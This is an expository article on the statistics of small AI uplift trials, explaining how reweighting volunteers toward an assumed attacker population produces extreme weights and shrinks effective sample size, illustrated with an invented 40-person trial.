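# Extreme weights and effective sample size in small AI uplift trials

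## Background: small uplift trials and reweighting to another population

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Uplift is the difference in performance that AI access causes. When each participant either succeeds or fails, uplift is usually the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. AI developers and governments use these trials, among other things, to judge whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. In those trials, the tasks are laboratory or hacking exercises that stand in for a real attack.

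The vocabulary is new and not fully settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments of this type, notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. The word also suggests a gain, although a trial can find zero or negative uplift.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the AI. However, random assignment does not make the participants resemble attackers.

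### Who takes part

Researchers cannot run uplift trials on people who plan attacks, because these people are few and do not volunteer for studies, and no ethics board would approve a study that gave them practice. Researchers instead recruit other volunteers as proxies. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomized 153 novices, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* used 157 participants as proxies for lower-skilled hackers.

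The best picture of how researchers run these studies comes from interviews reported in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed the 16 who agreed, in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, all but one of them randomized trials with at least two arms (the groups to which participants are randomly assigned). Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse by an attacker. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. A two-arm trial of median size would have about 55 people per arm. Most of the studies used convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach.

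These figures probably miss much of the field. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, and the sample includes studies of education and office work alongside the security ones. Trials of weapons-related tasks can be much smaller than the median. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies with 8, 10, 30, 57 and 100 participants (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a bioweapons planning trial with ten people per arm.

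The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw recruitment as a central limit on what their results mean. The students, professionals and domain experts they recruit differ from real adversaries in motives, incentives, constraints and skill with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

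A difference between volunteers and attackers distorts the uplift estimate only if uplift depends on that difference. Statisticians call a characteristic measured before the trial a covariate and, if the size of the effect varies with it, an effect modifier. Eye color is a covariate but presumably not an effect modifier. Laboratory experience very likely is one, and volunteers and attackers may differ greatly in it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, makes this objection to trials on novices. It argues that past attackers such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were not novices, and that the more worrying people have some expertise but are held back by a specific gap in knowledge or procedure. Such people are near-threshold actors, meaning that they almost succeed without AI and could succeed with a little help. If AI helps near-threshold actors much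 more than beginners, a trial full of beginners will understate the danger.

### From shares to weights

When trial participants differ from attackers, an analyst can recruit different people or keep the data and change how much each participant counts. In medicine, where patients in a trial often differ from patients in a clinic, the second approach has become a small field. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Transporting* that epidemiologists used to discuss such differences in the discussion section of a paper, and that formal methods have emerged over the past two decades. The analyst first names a target population, which is the population the estimate is meant to describe. The exercise is called generalizing if the trial drew its participants from that population, and transporting if some or all of that population could never have entered the trial. Attackers are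 a target population of the second kind, so an uplift figure recomputed by weighting participants to resemble them is a transported estimate.

The practitioners in the interview study named reweighting among the remedies available after a trial is over, but they meant it for correcting chance imbalance between the arms or the effects of dropout. Reweighting a sample of students to represent a population of attackers is a more demanding use of the same arithmetic. Paskov and colleagues add that no analysis after the fact can replace a sound design.

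The weight itself is a simple ratio. For a participant with covariate profile $x$,

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of the target population with profile } x}{\text{share of the trial with profile } x}.$$

A profile gets a weight above one if it is more common among attackers than among volunteers, and below one if it is less common.

The later calculations all use an invented trial with 40 participants, 20 per arm. A skills test before the trial sorts them into near-threshold participants and novices, and each arm has 2 near-threshold participants and 18 novices. In an analyst's threat model, 60% of the attackers who matter are near-threshold and 40% are novices. Near-threshold participants make up 10% of the trial, so each gets a weight of 0.60/0.10 = 6. Each novice gets a weight of 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44.

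Most of the literature writes the weight differently, in terms of the probability $\pi(x)$ that a person with profile $x$ takes part in the trial. There are two versions:

$$w_{\text{IP}}(x) \propto \frac{1}{\pi(x)}, \qquad w_{\text{IO}}(x) \propto \frac{1-\pi(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

The left-hand formula is the inverse-probability weight and the right-hand one the inverse-odds weight. Suppose that one in four people with some profile joins the trial. Each of them then represents four people, namely themselves and three who stayed out, and 1/π is indeed 4. If the target population consists only of those who stayed out, each participant represents three, which is what the inverse odds give. (The full formulas also divide by the probability of landing in a given arm. In a trial that splits people evenly this is one half for everybody, and it cancels later.)

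The choice between inverse probability and inverse odds weights depends on the target population. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals*, used inverse probabilities to estimate the treatment effect from a heart surgery trial in the whole cohort of 2,099 eligible patients, of whom 780 had agreed to randomization. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, consider that kind of target more common and reserve inverse odds for a target that resembles the people the study left out. Attackers are a separate population from the volunteers, so inverse odds are the natural choice here.

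Both versions are special cases of the share ratio. Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022), in *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*, derive them from the general form, which is the density of the covariates in the target population divided by their density in the trial. By Bayes' rule, a profile's share among participants is proportional to its share in the wider population times $\pi(x)$, so dividing the population share by the trial share gives $1/\pi(x)$, up to a constant. If the target is instead the population's non-participants, the numerator gains a factor of $1-\pi(x)$.

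In practice, $\pi(x)$ is hard to estimate. Investigators know exactly how they assigned people to arms, but *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights* notes that they typically do not know how people came to participate. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual approach. The analyst appends a separate sample from the target population to the trial data and fits a model, often a logistic regression, to predict from the covariates which rows belong to the trial.

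In the invented example, the analyst could generate 1,000 attacker profiles from the threat model, 600 near-threshold and 400 novice, and stack them on the 40 participants. The inverse odds are then 600/4, or 150, for the near-threshold participants and 400/36, or about 11.1, for the novices. The ratio between them is 13.5, the same as for the weights of 6 and 0.44, and only the ratio matters once the weights are normalized. Stacking the profiles adds no information about attackers. A cancer researcher can take the target shares from a registry of real patients, but no registry exists for attackers, so the 60% is an assumption whichever formula the analyst uses.

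Normalizing means dividing each participant's weight by the sum of the weights in that arm, so that the arm's weights add up to one. The estimate of uplift is then the difference between two weighted success rates:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} w_i} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{no AI}} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{no AI}} w_i},$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if participant $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is the Hájek estimator, which takes its name from a survey statistician. The older Horvitz–Thompson estimator skips the division by the sum of the weights, and it can misbehave badly. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the classic complaint: add the same constant to every outcome, which cannot change the effect of anything, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate changes.

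Suppose instead that random assignment had put 3 near-threshold participants in the AI arm and 1 in the other. The weights would still be 6 and 0.44, but they would sum to 25.6 in the AI arm and 14.4 in the other, instead of 20 in each. If all 40 participants succeeded, the unnormalized estimator would give success rates of 128% and 72%, an uplift of 56 percentage points in a trial where AI made no difference. The Hájek estimator would give 100% in both arms and an uplift of zero.

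Normalizing also makes the estimate less variable. In one set of simulations by Dahabreh and colleagues, with 200 trial participants in a cohort of 2,000, it cut the variance of the inverse-odds estimate from 4.45 to 1.13 but introduced a small bias. However, it does not guarantee that the two arms have the same mix of people after weighting. Webster-Clark and colleagues warn that weighting can increase a chance imbalance between arms, and suggest computing the weights separately for each arm. This problem does not arise in the example as first set out, because both arms have the same mix.

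The transported estimate is valid only if trial participants and members of the target population with the same measured covariates would get the same uplift on average. Every covariate profile in the target population must also be possible in the trial.

Dahabreh and colleagues call a slightly stricter form of the first condition strong and untestable. The condition could easily fail for attackers. A near-threshold volunteer who works office hours for a fee may give up where a determined attacker would spend another month. If persistence changes how much the AI helps, giving that volunteer a weight of 6 does not correct for this. An analyst who wants the attackers' success rate in each arm, as well as the difference between arms, needs an even stronger condition. Huitfeldt and colleagues explain that the covariates must then capture every cause of success that differs between the two populations,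 not just the effect modifiers.

### Two estimates from one trial

Here are the results of the invented trial, with the weights from above.

| Arm | Profile | Participants | Successes | Weight | Normalized weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | Near-threshold | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.30 |
| With AI | Novice | 18 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.022 |
| Without AI | Near-threshold | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Without AI | Novice | 18 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.022 |

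Without weights, 5 of 20 people succeed with AI and 3 of 20 without it. The success rates are 25% and 15%, so the uplift is 10 percentage points.

After weighting, the one near-threshold success in the AI arm contributes 0.30 and the four novice successes contribute 0.022 each, for a success rate of 38.9%. The arm without AI has only three novice successes, for a success rate of 6.7%. The transported uplift is 32 percentage points.

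The calculation can also be done separately for each profile. Uplift is 50 points among near-threshold participants (one of two against none of two) and 5.6 points among novices (four of eighteen against three of eighteen). Novices make up 90% of the trial, so its plain average is close to the novice figure. In the attacker population, the near-threshold figure has a weight of 60% and contributes 30 of the 32 points, all based on four participants.

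The argument for the second number is that it estimates uplift in the population of concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to define the target population separately from the sample and to report how well the two match. By that standard, the 10-point figure describes a population of volunteers who are not the people of concern. If the threat model is roughly right and near-threshold people do gain more, 10 points is too low, and recruiting more volunteers in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

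But an estimate that targets the right population can still be further from the truth than one that doesn't. Simulations by Dahabreh and colleagues, in which the true effect is known, illustrate this. They made participation depend strongly on an effect modifier. With 200 participants in a cohort of 2,000, the unweighted estimate was off by 0.77 on average, with a variance of 0.08. The normalized inverse-odds estimate was off by only 0.06 on average, but its variance was 1.13. The mean squared error, a standard measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is the square of the average error plus the variance. It comes to about 0.67 for the unweighted estimate and 1.13 for the weighted one, so by this measure the analyst would have done better to ignore the mismatch. With 1,000 participants, the weighted estimate did better, at 0.25 against 0.45 for the unweighted one.

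Those simulations had a continuous outcome and three continuous covariates, so their crossover point does not carry over to a trial with two profiles and a yes-or-no result. But the invented trial has 40 participants, a fifth as many as the smaller simulated sample, and only four of them have the profile that dominates the target population. Readers will care more about the 32-point figure for the attackers than the 10-point figure for the volunteers, so it matters how far the attacker figure can be trusted.

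## Why small trials produce extreme weights

The near-threshold weight of 6 in the invented trial is 60% divided by 10%. The 60% comes from the threat model. The 10% comes from the trial's sample, in which 4 of 40 people were near-threshold, and another round of recruitment could easily have brought in 2 or 8. A large weight can therefore reflect a real difference between volunteers and attackers, chance in who signed up, or both.

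### Real differences between the populations

If 10% really is the near-threshold share among all the people the recruiters could reach, a trial of 4,000 would include about 400 near-threshold people, each with a weight of about 6. Recruiting more people from the same pool does not lower the weight, but it does mean that more people represent the attackers, so a weight of 6 is much less worrying in a trial of 4,000 than in a trial of 40.

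Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, worked out what a mismatch costs when the covariates sort people into a fixed set of profiles. If the analyst knows the true shares, the weighted estimate (in its unnormalized form) is correct on average, and its variance is exactly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_R[w(X)\,\tau(X)] + \mathbb{E}_R[w(X)^2\,V(X)]}{n}.$$

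Here $n$ is the number of participants, and $p_T(x)$ and $p_R(x)$ are the shares of profile $x$ in the target population and in the population the trial draws on. The weight $w(x)$ is the ratio $p_T(x)/p_R(x)$. $\tau(x)$ is the uplift among people with profile $x$, and $V(x)$ measures how noisy an uplift estimate from them is. The subscript $R$ marks averages over the population the trial draws on.

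The second term contains the square of the weight. Averaging over the trial cancels one factor of $p_R$, so the noise from each profile is multiplied by $p_T^2/p_R$. This multiplier is 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6 for near-threshold people and 0.4²/0.9 ≈ 0.18 for novices. If the trial had recruited the same mix of people as the attacker population, the multipliers would be 0.6 and 0.4. The mismatch therefore makes noise in the near-threshold results count six times as much as it would in a matched trial of the same size.

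Reweighting does not always make an estimate noisier, though. Colnet and colleagues ran simulations with patient characteristics from a large trauma trial and a French trauma registry, and the reweighted estimate was about as precise as the trial's own. The patients with large weights were those treated early, and their simulated outcomes were more predictable, so the weights amplified less noise. An uplift trial could benefit in the same way if near-threshold people nearly always succeeded with AI and nearly always failed without it. But a yes-or-no result is most variable when the success rate is near 50%, and near-threshold people are likely to have a rate close to that in at least one arm.

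A small sample that matches its target population well can have ordinary weights. In *Enhancing the Generalizability of Impact Studies in Education*, a guide for the US Department of Education, Tipton and Olsen (2022) describe an invented study of 40 schools, whose recruiters planned the sample around the target population. The schools fall into five strata of 3 to 12 schools each, and the largest weight is about four times the smallest. In the invented uplift trial, which also has 40 participants, the ratio is 13.5.

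### Shares counted from a handful of people

If $k$ of the 40 participants are near-threshold, each gets a weight of 0.60/(k/40), or 24/k. The weight is 12 if there are two such participants, 6 if there are four and 3 if there are eight. If the true share is 10%, a trial of 40 will have two or fewer near-threshold people about 22% of the time and eight or more about 4% of the time. In a trial of 400, the weight would stay between roughly 4.6 and 8.6 in 95% of cases.

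The errors are also lopsided. Halving the number of near-threshold participants from four to two adds 6 to the weight, while doubling it from four to eight subtracts only 3. Across all possible trials of 40 with at least one near-threshold participant, the average weight is about 7.8, although the true ratio of shares is 6.

Colnet and colleagues proved that, for large trials, weights that use the trial share counted in the sample give a less variable estimate than weights that use the true share, even if the true share is known. Using the counted share removes the first term in the variance formula.

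The two near-threshold participants have to represent 60% of the attackers, so each needs a weight of 12, for a combined 24 out of a total of 40. If the analyst gave each of them the "true" weight of 6 instead, they would represent only 43% after normalizing, and the estimate would describe a different population from the one in the threat model. The weight of 12 is correct for this sample, but the sample has too few near-threshold participants.

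The target share can also come from a small sample. If an analyst derived the 60% from the profiles of 20 known attackers, its standard error would be about 11 percentage points, and the near-threshold weight could easily be 5 or 7. Colnet and colleagues account for this with a term equal to the variance of $\tau(X)$ in the target population divided by $m$, the number of people in the target sample. With the uplifts from the invented trial (50 points for near-threshold people and 5.6 for novices) and 20 attacker profiles, this term alone corresponds to an error of about 5 points. With 1,000 profiles, the error falls below one point. For profiles generated from a threat model, $m$ is arbitrary, so the term means little.

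Better recruitment would not remove the problem of small counts. Tipton, Hallberg and colleagues (2017), in *Implications of Small Samples for Generalization*, examined samples of 10 to 70 sites, the usual range in education research. They found that even random samples of sites could differ greatly from the population by chance, and concluded that it is difficult to draw sharp inferences about large populations from small experiments.

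Suppose researchers in the invented trial could recruit attackers at random. An arm of 20 would have 12 near-threshold people on average, but anything from 8 to 16 would be unremarkable. With 8, the near-threshold people would have a weight of 1.5 and the novices 0.67. With 16, the weights would be 0.75 and 2. These weights are mild, so chance alone does not explain weights of 12 or 24 here. Weights that large require a profile that is common among attackers and rare among volunteers, so that a difference of two or three people changes its trial share by a large factor.

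Tipton and colleagues also found that many of the statistics for judging how well a sample matches a population depend on the sample size and the number of covariates. The usual cutoffs, which come from larger observational studies, are therefore too strict for small samples. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure the Generalizability of Clinical Trials*, saw the same pattern in simulated trials that were all random samples. One of their measures, the C-statistic, is 0.5 when a model cannot distinguish trial participants from the rest of the population and 1 when it can do so perfectly. Its average fell by 0.14, toward 0.5, as the trials grew from 20 to 1,000 patients, and rose with the number of covariates. A poor match score for a trial of 40 volunteers is therefore partly due to the small sample size.

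### Profiles that nobody in the trial has

An arm may also have no near-threshold people at all. If 10% of recruits are near-threshold, the probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for an arm of 20, and about 23% for at least one of two such arms. Even if exactly four near-threshold people sign up, simple random assignment of 20 people to each arm puts all four in the same arm about 11% of the time. Researchers can prevent such a split by stratifying, or randomizing near-threshold people and novices separately.

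*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) distinguishes these random gaps from structural ones, where people with the profile could never have entered the trial.

The calculation can still run when one arm has nobody with a given profile. Suppose all four near-threshold people land in the AI arm and the analyst keeps the weights of 6 and 0.44. After normalizing, near-threshold people make up 77% of the AI arm and none of the arm without AI. If AI makes no difference, and near-threshold people succeed half the time and novices a fifth of the time, the expected estimate is still an uplift of 23 percentage points, all of it due to comparing more skilled people with less skilled ones. Computing the weights separately in each arm would reveal the problem, because the near-threshold weight in the arm without AI would require dividing by zero.

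Colnet and colleagues give an upper limit on the average bias from empty profiles. When the analyst counts the trial shares from the sample,

$$|\text{bias}| \le \left(1-\min_x p_R(x)\right)^{n}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[|\tau(X)|\big].$$

The first factor is the probability that the rarest profile is missing from the whole trial, which shrinks exponentially as the trial grows. With 40 participants and a 10% share for the rarest profile, it is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The second factor is the average size of the uplift among attackers, which is 0.32 in the invented trial. The bias is therefore at most about half a percentage point.

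That limit applies to an estimator that needs each profile to appear at least once in the trial, in either arm. Comparing the two arms within each profile requires every profile to appear in both. When half the participants get AI, Colnet and colleagues' limit for this comparison replaces 0.9⁴⁰ with 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. It also replaces the average uplift with the sum of the attackers' success rates in the two arms, about 0.46 here. The limit on the bias is then about 6 percentage points with 40 participants and about a quarter of a point with 100.

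Both figures are averages over all the trials that could have happened, most of which have no empty profile, so they understate the problem in a trial that does have one. Near-threshold people contribute 30 of the 32 points in the transported estimate. If none had signed up, the trial would contain no information about those 30 points.

Tipton and Olsen warn that merging an empty profile with a neighboring one assumes the effect is the same in both, which can't be tested. In the invented trial, merging would mean treating near-threshold attackers as novices, even though the analyst reweighted the trial because those two groups probably differ.

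### Traits multiply

So far the example has had one covariate with two levels. An analyst who takes the threat model seriously will want more, such as laboratory training, skill with AI and plenty of free time. Suppose 60% of attackers and 20% of volunteers have each of these traits, and the traits are independent of each other. If the analyst weights on one trait, people who have it get a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3. With two traits, people who have both get a weight of 9, and with three, people who have all of them get a weight of 27.

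| Traits held | Share of target | Share of trial population | Weight | Expected number among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 21.6% | 0.8% | 27 | 0.3 |
| Two | 43.2% | 9.6% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| One | 28.8% | 38.4% | 0.75 | 15.4 |
| None | 6.4% | 51.2% | 0.125 | 20.5 |

None of the three differences looks drastic by itself, but together they leave about four of the 40 participants to represent 65% of the attackers. In 73% of such trials, no participant has the full set of traits, although more than a fifth of attackers do.

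If the trial does include one such person, the weight depends heavily on the method. The counting rule gives a weight of 8.6, because this participant is 1/40 of the trial and represents 21.6% of the target. A model that multiplies the ratios for the separate traits gives about 27, which is nearly half of the total weight in the trial. The second weight is too high because the model uses the profile's long-run frequency, 0.8%, in a sample where the profile happens to be three times as common. Real traits are also rarely independent. If the few volunteers with laboratory training also tend to be skilled with AI, the full profile is more common than the table implies. If the traits go together mainly among attackers, the weight is even larger than 27.

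With $d$ yes-or-no covariates there are $2^d$ profiles. Colnet and colleagues point out that the bias and variance then depend on $n/2^d$, the average number of participants per profile, and can become very large when this ratio is small. A trial of 40 participants averages 5 per profile with three covariates and 1.25 with five, counting both arms together.

An analyst can match only the average of each trait instead of the share of every combination of traits. One-step weighting takes a similar approach. Even then, there may be no weights that match all the averages. *Can We Trust PAICs in Rare Diseases?* (Parkitny, Aballéa and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in rare-disease research, where analysts reweight the patients in one small trial to match the published averages of another. Some weighted mix of the people in the trial must match all the target averages at once, which may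 be impossible even if each average lies within the trial's range for that trait.

Weighting can fail with just two of the traits. In the target, 60% of people have laboratory training and 60% are skilled with AI. Suppose nobody in an arm has both traits. However the analyst weights the participants, the two shares add up to at most 100%, and the target needs 120%. With the shares in the table, an arm of 20 has nobody with both traits about 44% of the time. If one person has both, weights can match the target (provided some of the others have only the first trait and some only the second), but that person must get at least 20% of the arm's weight. Parkitny and colleagues describe this as the general pattern when overlap is poor, with the weight concentrating on people at the edge of the sample, who are not necessarily closest to the target's averages.

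Reweighting can also be ineffective in larger studies. In *Redefining Populations of Inference for Generalizations from Small Studies*, Chan, Oh and Wilson (2022) revisit an Indiana trial in which 54 schools volunteered to test a student assessment system. Earlier researchers had tried to generalize its results to 1,460 schools using 14 covariates. With so few schools in the sample, some in the wider population probably have no close match. Chan and colleagues report that Tipton's team, which had worked on the same trial, found that reweighting was not always effective.

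### Which traits to include

Each added trait can multiply the weights, so the choice of traits matters a great deal, but published advice on it conflicts. Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*, call it good practice to include as many potential effect modifiers as possible, to avoid missing an important one. Colnet and colleagues observe that applied researchers usually go further and include almost every covariate they have.

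Colnet and colleagues' own results favor a shorter list. They consider a covariate that is shifted, meaning that its distribution differs between the trial and the target, but that does not modify the effect. Weighting on it corrects nothing. If it is also independent of the other covariates, then in large trials it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

$$\sum_v \frac{p_T(v)^2}{p_R(v)},$$

where the sum runs over its possible values $v$. This is always more than one for a shifted covariate. For a trait with shares of 60% and 20%, the factor is 0.36/0.2 + 0.16/0.8, which is exactly 2. If only one of the three traits in the table modifies uplift, including the other two multiplies the variance by four. The analyst might as well have discarded three quarters of the participants.

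The reverse case is a covariate that modifies the effect but has the same distribution in both populations. It is not needed to remove bias, so researchers may well leave it out. Colnet and colleagues show that including it lowers the variance in large trials, again if it is independent of the other covariates, because it corrects for chance differences between the sample and the target. They also warn that including too many covariates of any kind creates empty profiles. In a trial of 40, that problem probably outweighs the gain in precision.

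Reweighting a trial can make its estimate much less precise. In an application that Ling and colleagues use as their running example, researchers reweighted ten trials of treatments for substance use disorders to resemble patients across the United States, using nine covariates. The standard error of the estimate rose in eight trials, more than tripling in two of them, and fell in the remaining two.

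The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because Ling and colleagues recommend including many *effect modifiers*, chosen from clinical knowledge and prior evidence, while the variance penalty applies to covariates that are not effect modifiers. But an analyst cannot tell from a small trial which covariates are effect modifiers. Learning whether uplift varies with a trait requires comparing uplift among people with and without it, and in the invented trial one of those groups has only four people. The analyst therefore has to choose covariates using knowledge from outside the trial. Colnet and colleagues want physicians and epidemiologists to pick a limited set. In an uplift trial, people who know how attacks fail would make that choice before anyone sees the results.

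A long list of covariates is safer in one respect, because leaving out a shifted effect modifier biases the estimate however large the trial is, and the weights don't reveal the bias. The harm from an unnecessary covariate is at least visible as larger weights. But a trial with a few dozen participants is too small to adjust for every trait that might matter. Each extra trait also requires another guess about attackers, because its share in the target population has to come from the threat model. A trait is a poor candidate for inclusion if experts have no firm reason to think it modifies uplift and nobody knows how common it is among attackers.

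### Selection models with too few participants

The analyst can estimate weights by counting when there are only two or three yes-or-no traits. With more covariates, or continuous ones such as years of experience, the analyst usually fits a logistic regression for trial membership. The inverse-odds weight from this model is proportional to $e^{-\theta \cdot x}$, where $x$ is the vector of a participant's covariates and $\theta$ is the vector of fitted coefficients, so errors in the coefficients affect the weight exponentially.

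A logistic regression model has no maximum likelihood fit if some linear combination of the covariates perfectly splits the two groups, as Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) explain in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*. Statisticians call such data separated. Larger coefficients keep improving the fit, so no set of coefficients is best.

Chardon and colleagues describe two causes of separation that reinforce each other. More covariates give the model more ways to draw a dividing line, and a strong real difference pushes the groups apart. Candès and Sur analyzed a large-sample setting with a sharp threshold, which depends on how strong the difference is. The fit almost certainly exists if the ratio of covariates to observations is below the threshold, and almost certainly does not if it is above. A small uplift trial faces both problems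 if it has a long list of covariates and volunteers who are very unlike attackers.

Suppose the data are separated because a combined skill score puts every volunteer below every modeled attacker. If two volunteers are one point apart and the fitted coefficient is 1 per point, the one closer to the attackers gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. At a coefficient of 5 the ratio is 148, and at 10 it is about 22,000. As the coefficient grows, the volunteer closest to the attackers ends up with nearly all the weight, and the exact split depends on when the software stops iterating. Nearly separated data cause a similar problem. The fit exists, but Chardon and colleagues note that the fitted probabilities are then close to 0 or 1.

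Separation can be common in simulations of small trials, although these simulations concern models that predict outcomes, not participation. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) reports separation in up to just over 30% of simulated trials with 30 or 60 people and strongly predictive covariates. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), which deals with dose-finding studies, reports complete separation in 18% of 10,000 simulated trials with 49 participants, but very rarely in larger samples.

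In the 2026 simulations, separation caused by the covariates did little harm to treatment effects estimated from outcome models, but this result does not carry over to weights. The treatment effect calculations average predicted probabilities, and changing one probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 hardly changes an average. In a selection model, the same change divides a participant's inverse-odds weight by about 100.

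A logistic model can also separate the arms of a trial when there is no real difference between them. *An evaluation of inverse probability weighting using the propensity score* simulated trials that randomly split 40 people into two arms, then used logistic models to predict each person's arm from their covariates. Because the split was random, the covariates had no real relationship to the arm. With one covariate, an average of 4.3 people still had fitted scores outside the range that the two arms shared. With six covariates, the average was 7.6, and the highest count in 2,000 simulations was 29. With 200 people and six covariates, the average was only 5.4.

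Generating more attacker profiles does not solve this problem. A thousand simulated attackers would describe the attacker population in more detail, but the trial would still have only 40 volunteers. A common rule of thumb for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which Parkitny and colleagues cite, allows one covariate for every ten observed events. If the same rule holds for a selection model, where the rarer event is being in the trial, 40 participants can support about four covariates, or two if the analyst fits the weights separately in each arm.

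Penalties on large coefficients, known as regularization, reduce overfitting, but they help less when the groups really are far apart. *‘Not finding causal effect’ is not ‘finding no causal effect’*, a critique of a study of school closures and COVID-19, found that a model of which places closed their schools separated the data so thoroughly that most of the sample had almost no weight. Adding a penalty helped slightly, but the separation remained. The critique suggests that the covariates may have almost determined which places closed their schools, so hardly any places that closed them were comparable to places that didn't. A penalized model of volunteers and attackers could have the same problem. The penalty can keep the coefficients finite, but matching the target will still require giving most of the weight to the few volunteers who resemble attackers.

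## Effective sample size and how weighting reduces it

If two of the 20 people in an arm hold most of the weight, the arm's success rate is less precise than it would be if all 20 counted equally. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted participants that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample.

### Kish's formula

The standard formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Zhang, Bujkiewicz and Jackson (2024) set out its derivation in *Three new methodologies for calculating the effective sample size*, which deals with reweighted medical trials. The derivation assumes that the outcomes $Y_i$ of the $n$ participants are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and it treats the weights $w_i$ as fixed numbers. The variance of the weighted mean is then

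$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\sum w_i Y_i}{\sum w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}.$$

The plain mean of $m$ participants has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

If the weights are normalized to sum to 1, ESS is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals $n$ when everyone has the same weight and approaches 1 as one person's share of the total weight approaches 1.

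The formula can also be written in terms of how spread out the weights are. Let $\bar w$ be their mean and $s$ their standard deviation (dividing by $n$, not $n-1$). Then $\sum w_i = n\bar w$ and $\sum w_i^2 = n(\bar w^2 + s^2)$, so

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n^2\bar w^2}{n(\bar w^2+s^2)} = \frac{n}{1+\text{CV}^2}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{s}{\bar w}.$$

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. It measures their relative spread, so doubling every weight doesn't change the effective sample size. The denominator, $1+\text{CV}^2$, is the factor by which uneven weights multiply the variance. Survey statisticians call it Kish's design effect.

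When each profile's weight is its target share $p_T$ divided by its trial share $p_R$, the design effect equals the sum of $p_T^2/p_R$ over the profiles. This sum is also Colnet and colleagues' variance penalty for an unnecessary covariate.

### ESS in the invented trial

Each arm has two near-threshold participants with a weight of 6 each and 18 novices with a weight of 0.44 each. The weights add up to 20 and their squares to 75.6, so ESS is 400/75.6, or 5.3. The weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.67, so the other version of the formula, 20/(1 + 1.67²), also gives 5.3.

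Under Kish's assumptions, weighting therefore makes the variance of each arm's success rate 3.8 times as large and nearly doubles its standard error. It also raises the smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect. With $m$ people per arm and the usual 5% significance level, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of

$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{2/m}$$

standard deviations. This is about 0.9 for 20 people per arm and 1.7 for 5.3. (The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is optimistic for so few people.)

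The transported uplift of 32 percentage points is about 0.8 standard deviations, using the standard deviation implied by the two weighted success rates. If the true uplift among attackers were that large, a trial with 20 equally weighted people per arm would detect it about 75% of the time, compared with about 27% for a trial with an ESS of 5.3 per arm.

Recruiting more novices hardly helps. If $k$ of the $n$ people in an arm are near-threshold and together represent 60% of the target, then

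$$\frac{1}{\text{ESS}} = \frac{0.6^2}{k} + \frac{0.4^2}{n-k}.$$

The first term alone keeps ESS below $k/0.36$, which is 5.6 when $k$ is 2. Adding 100 novices to each arm would raise ESS only from 5.3 to 5.5, while replacing one novice with a near-threshold person would raise it to 7.7.

If recruiters cannot change the mix, they need about 76 people per arm to reach an ESS of 20. Researchers rarely plan for this. According to *Parametric G‐computation for compatible indirect treatment comparisons with limited individual patient data*, they usually choose a drug trial's sample size for its main comparison, even when the manufacturer expects to adjust the results to another population later. The paper recommends a sample large enough for the adjusted analysis.

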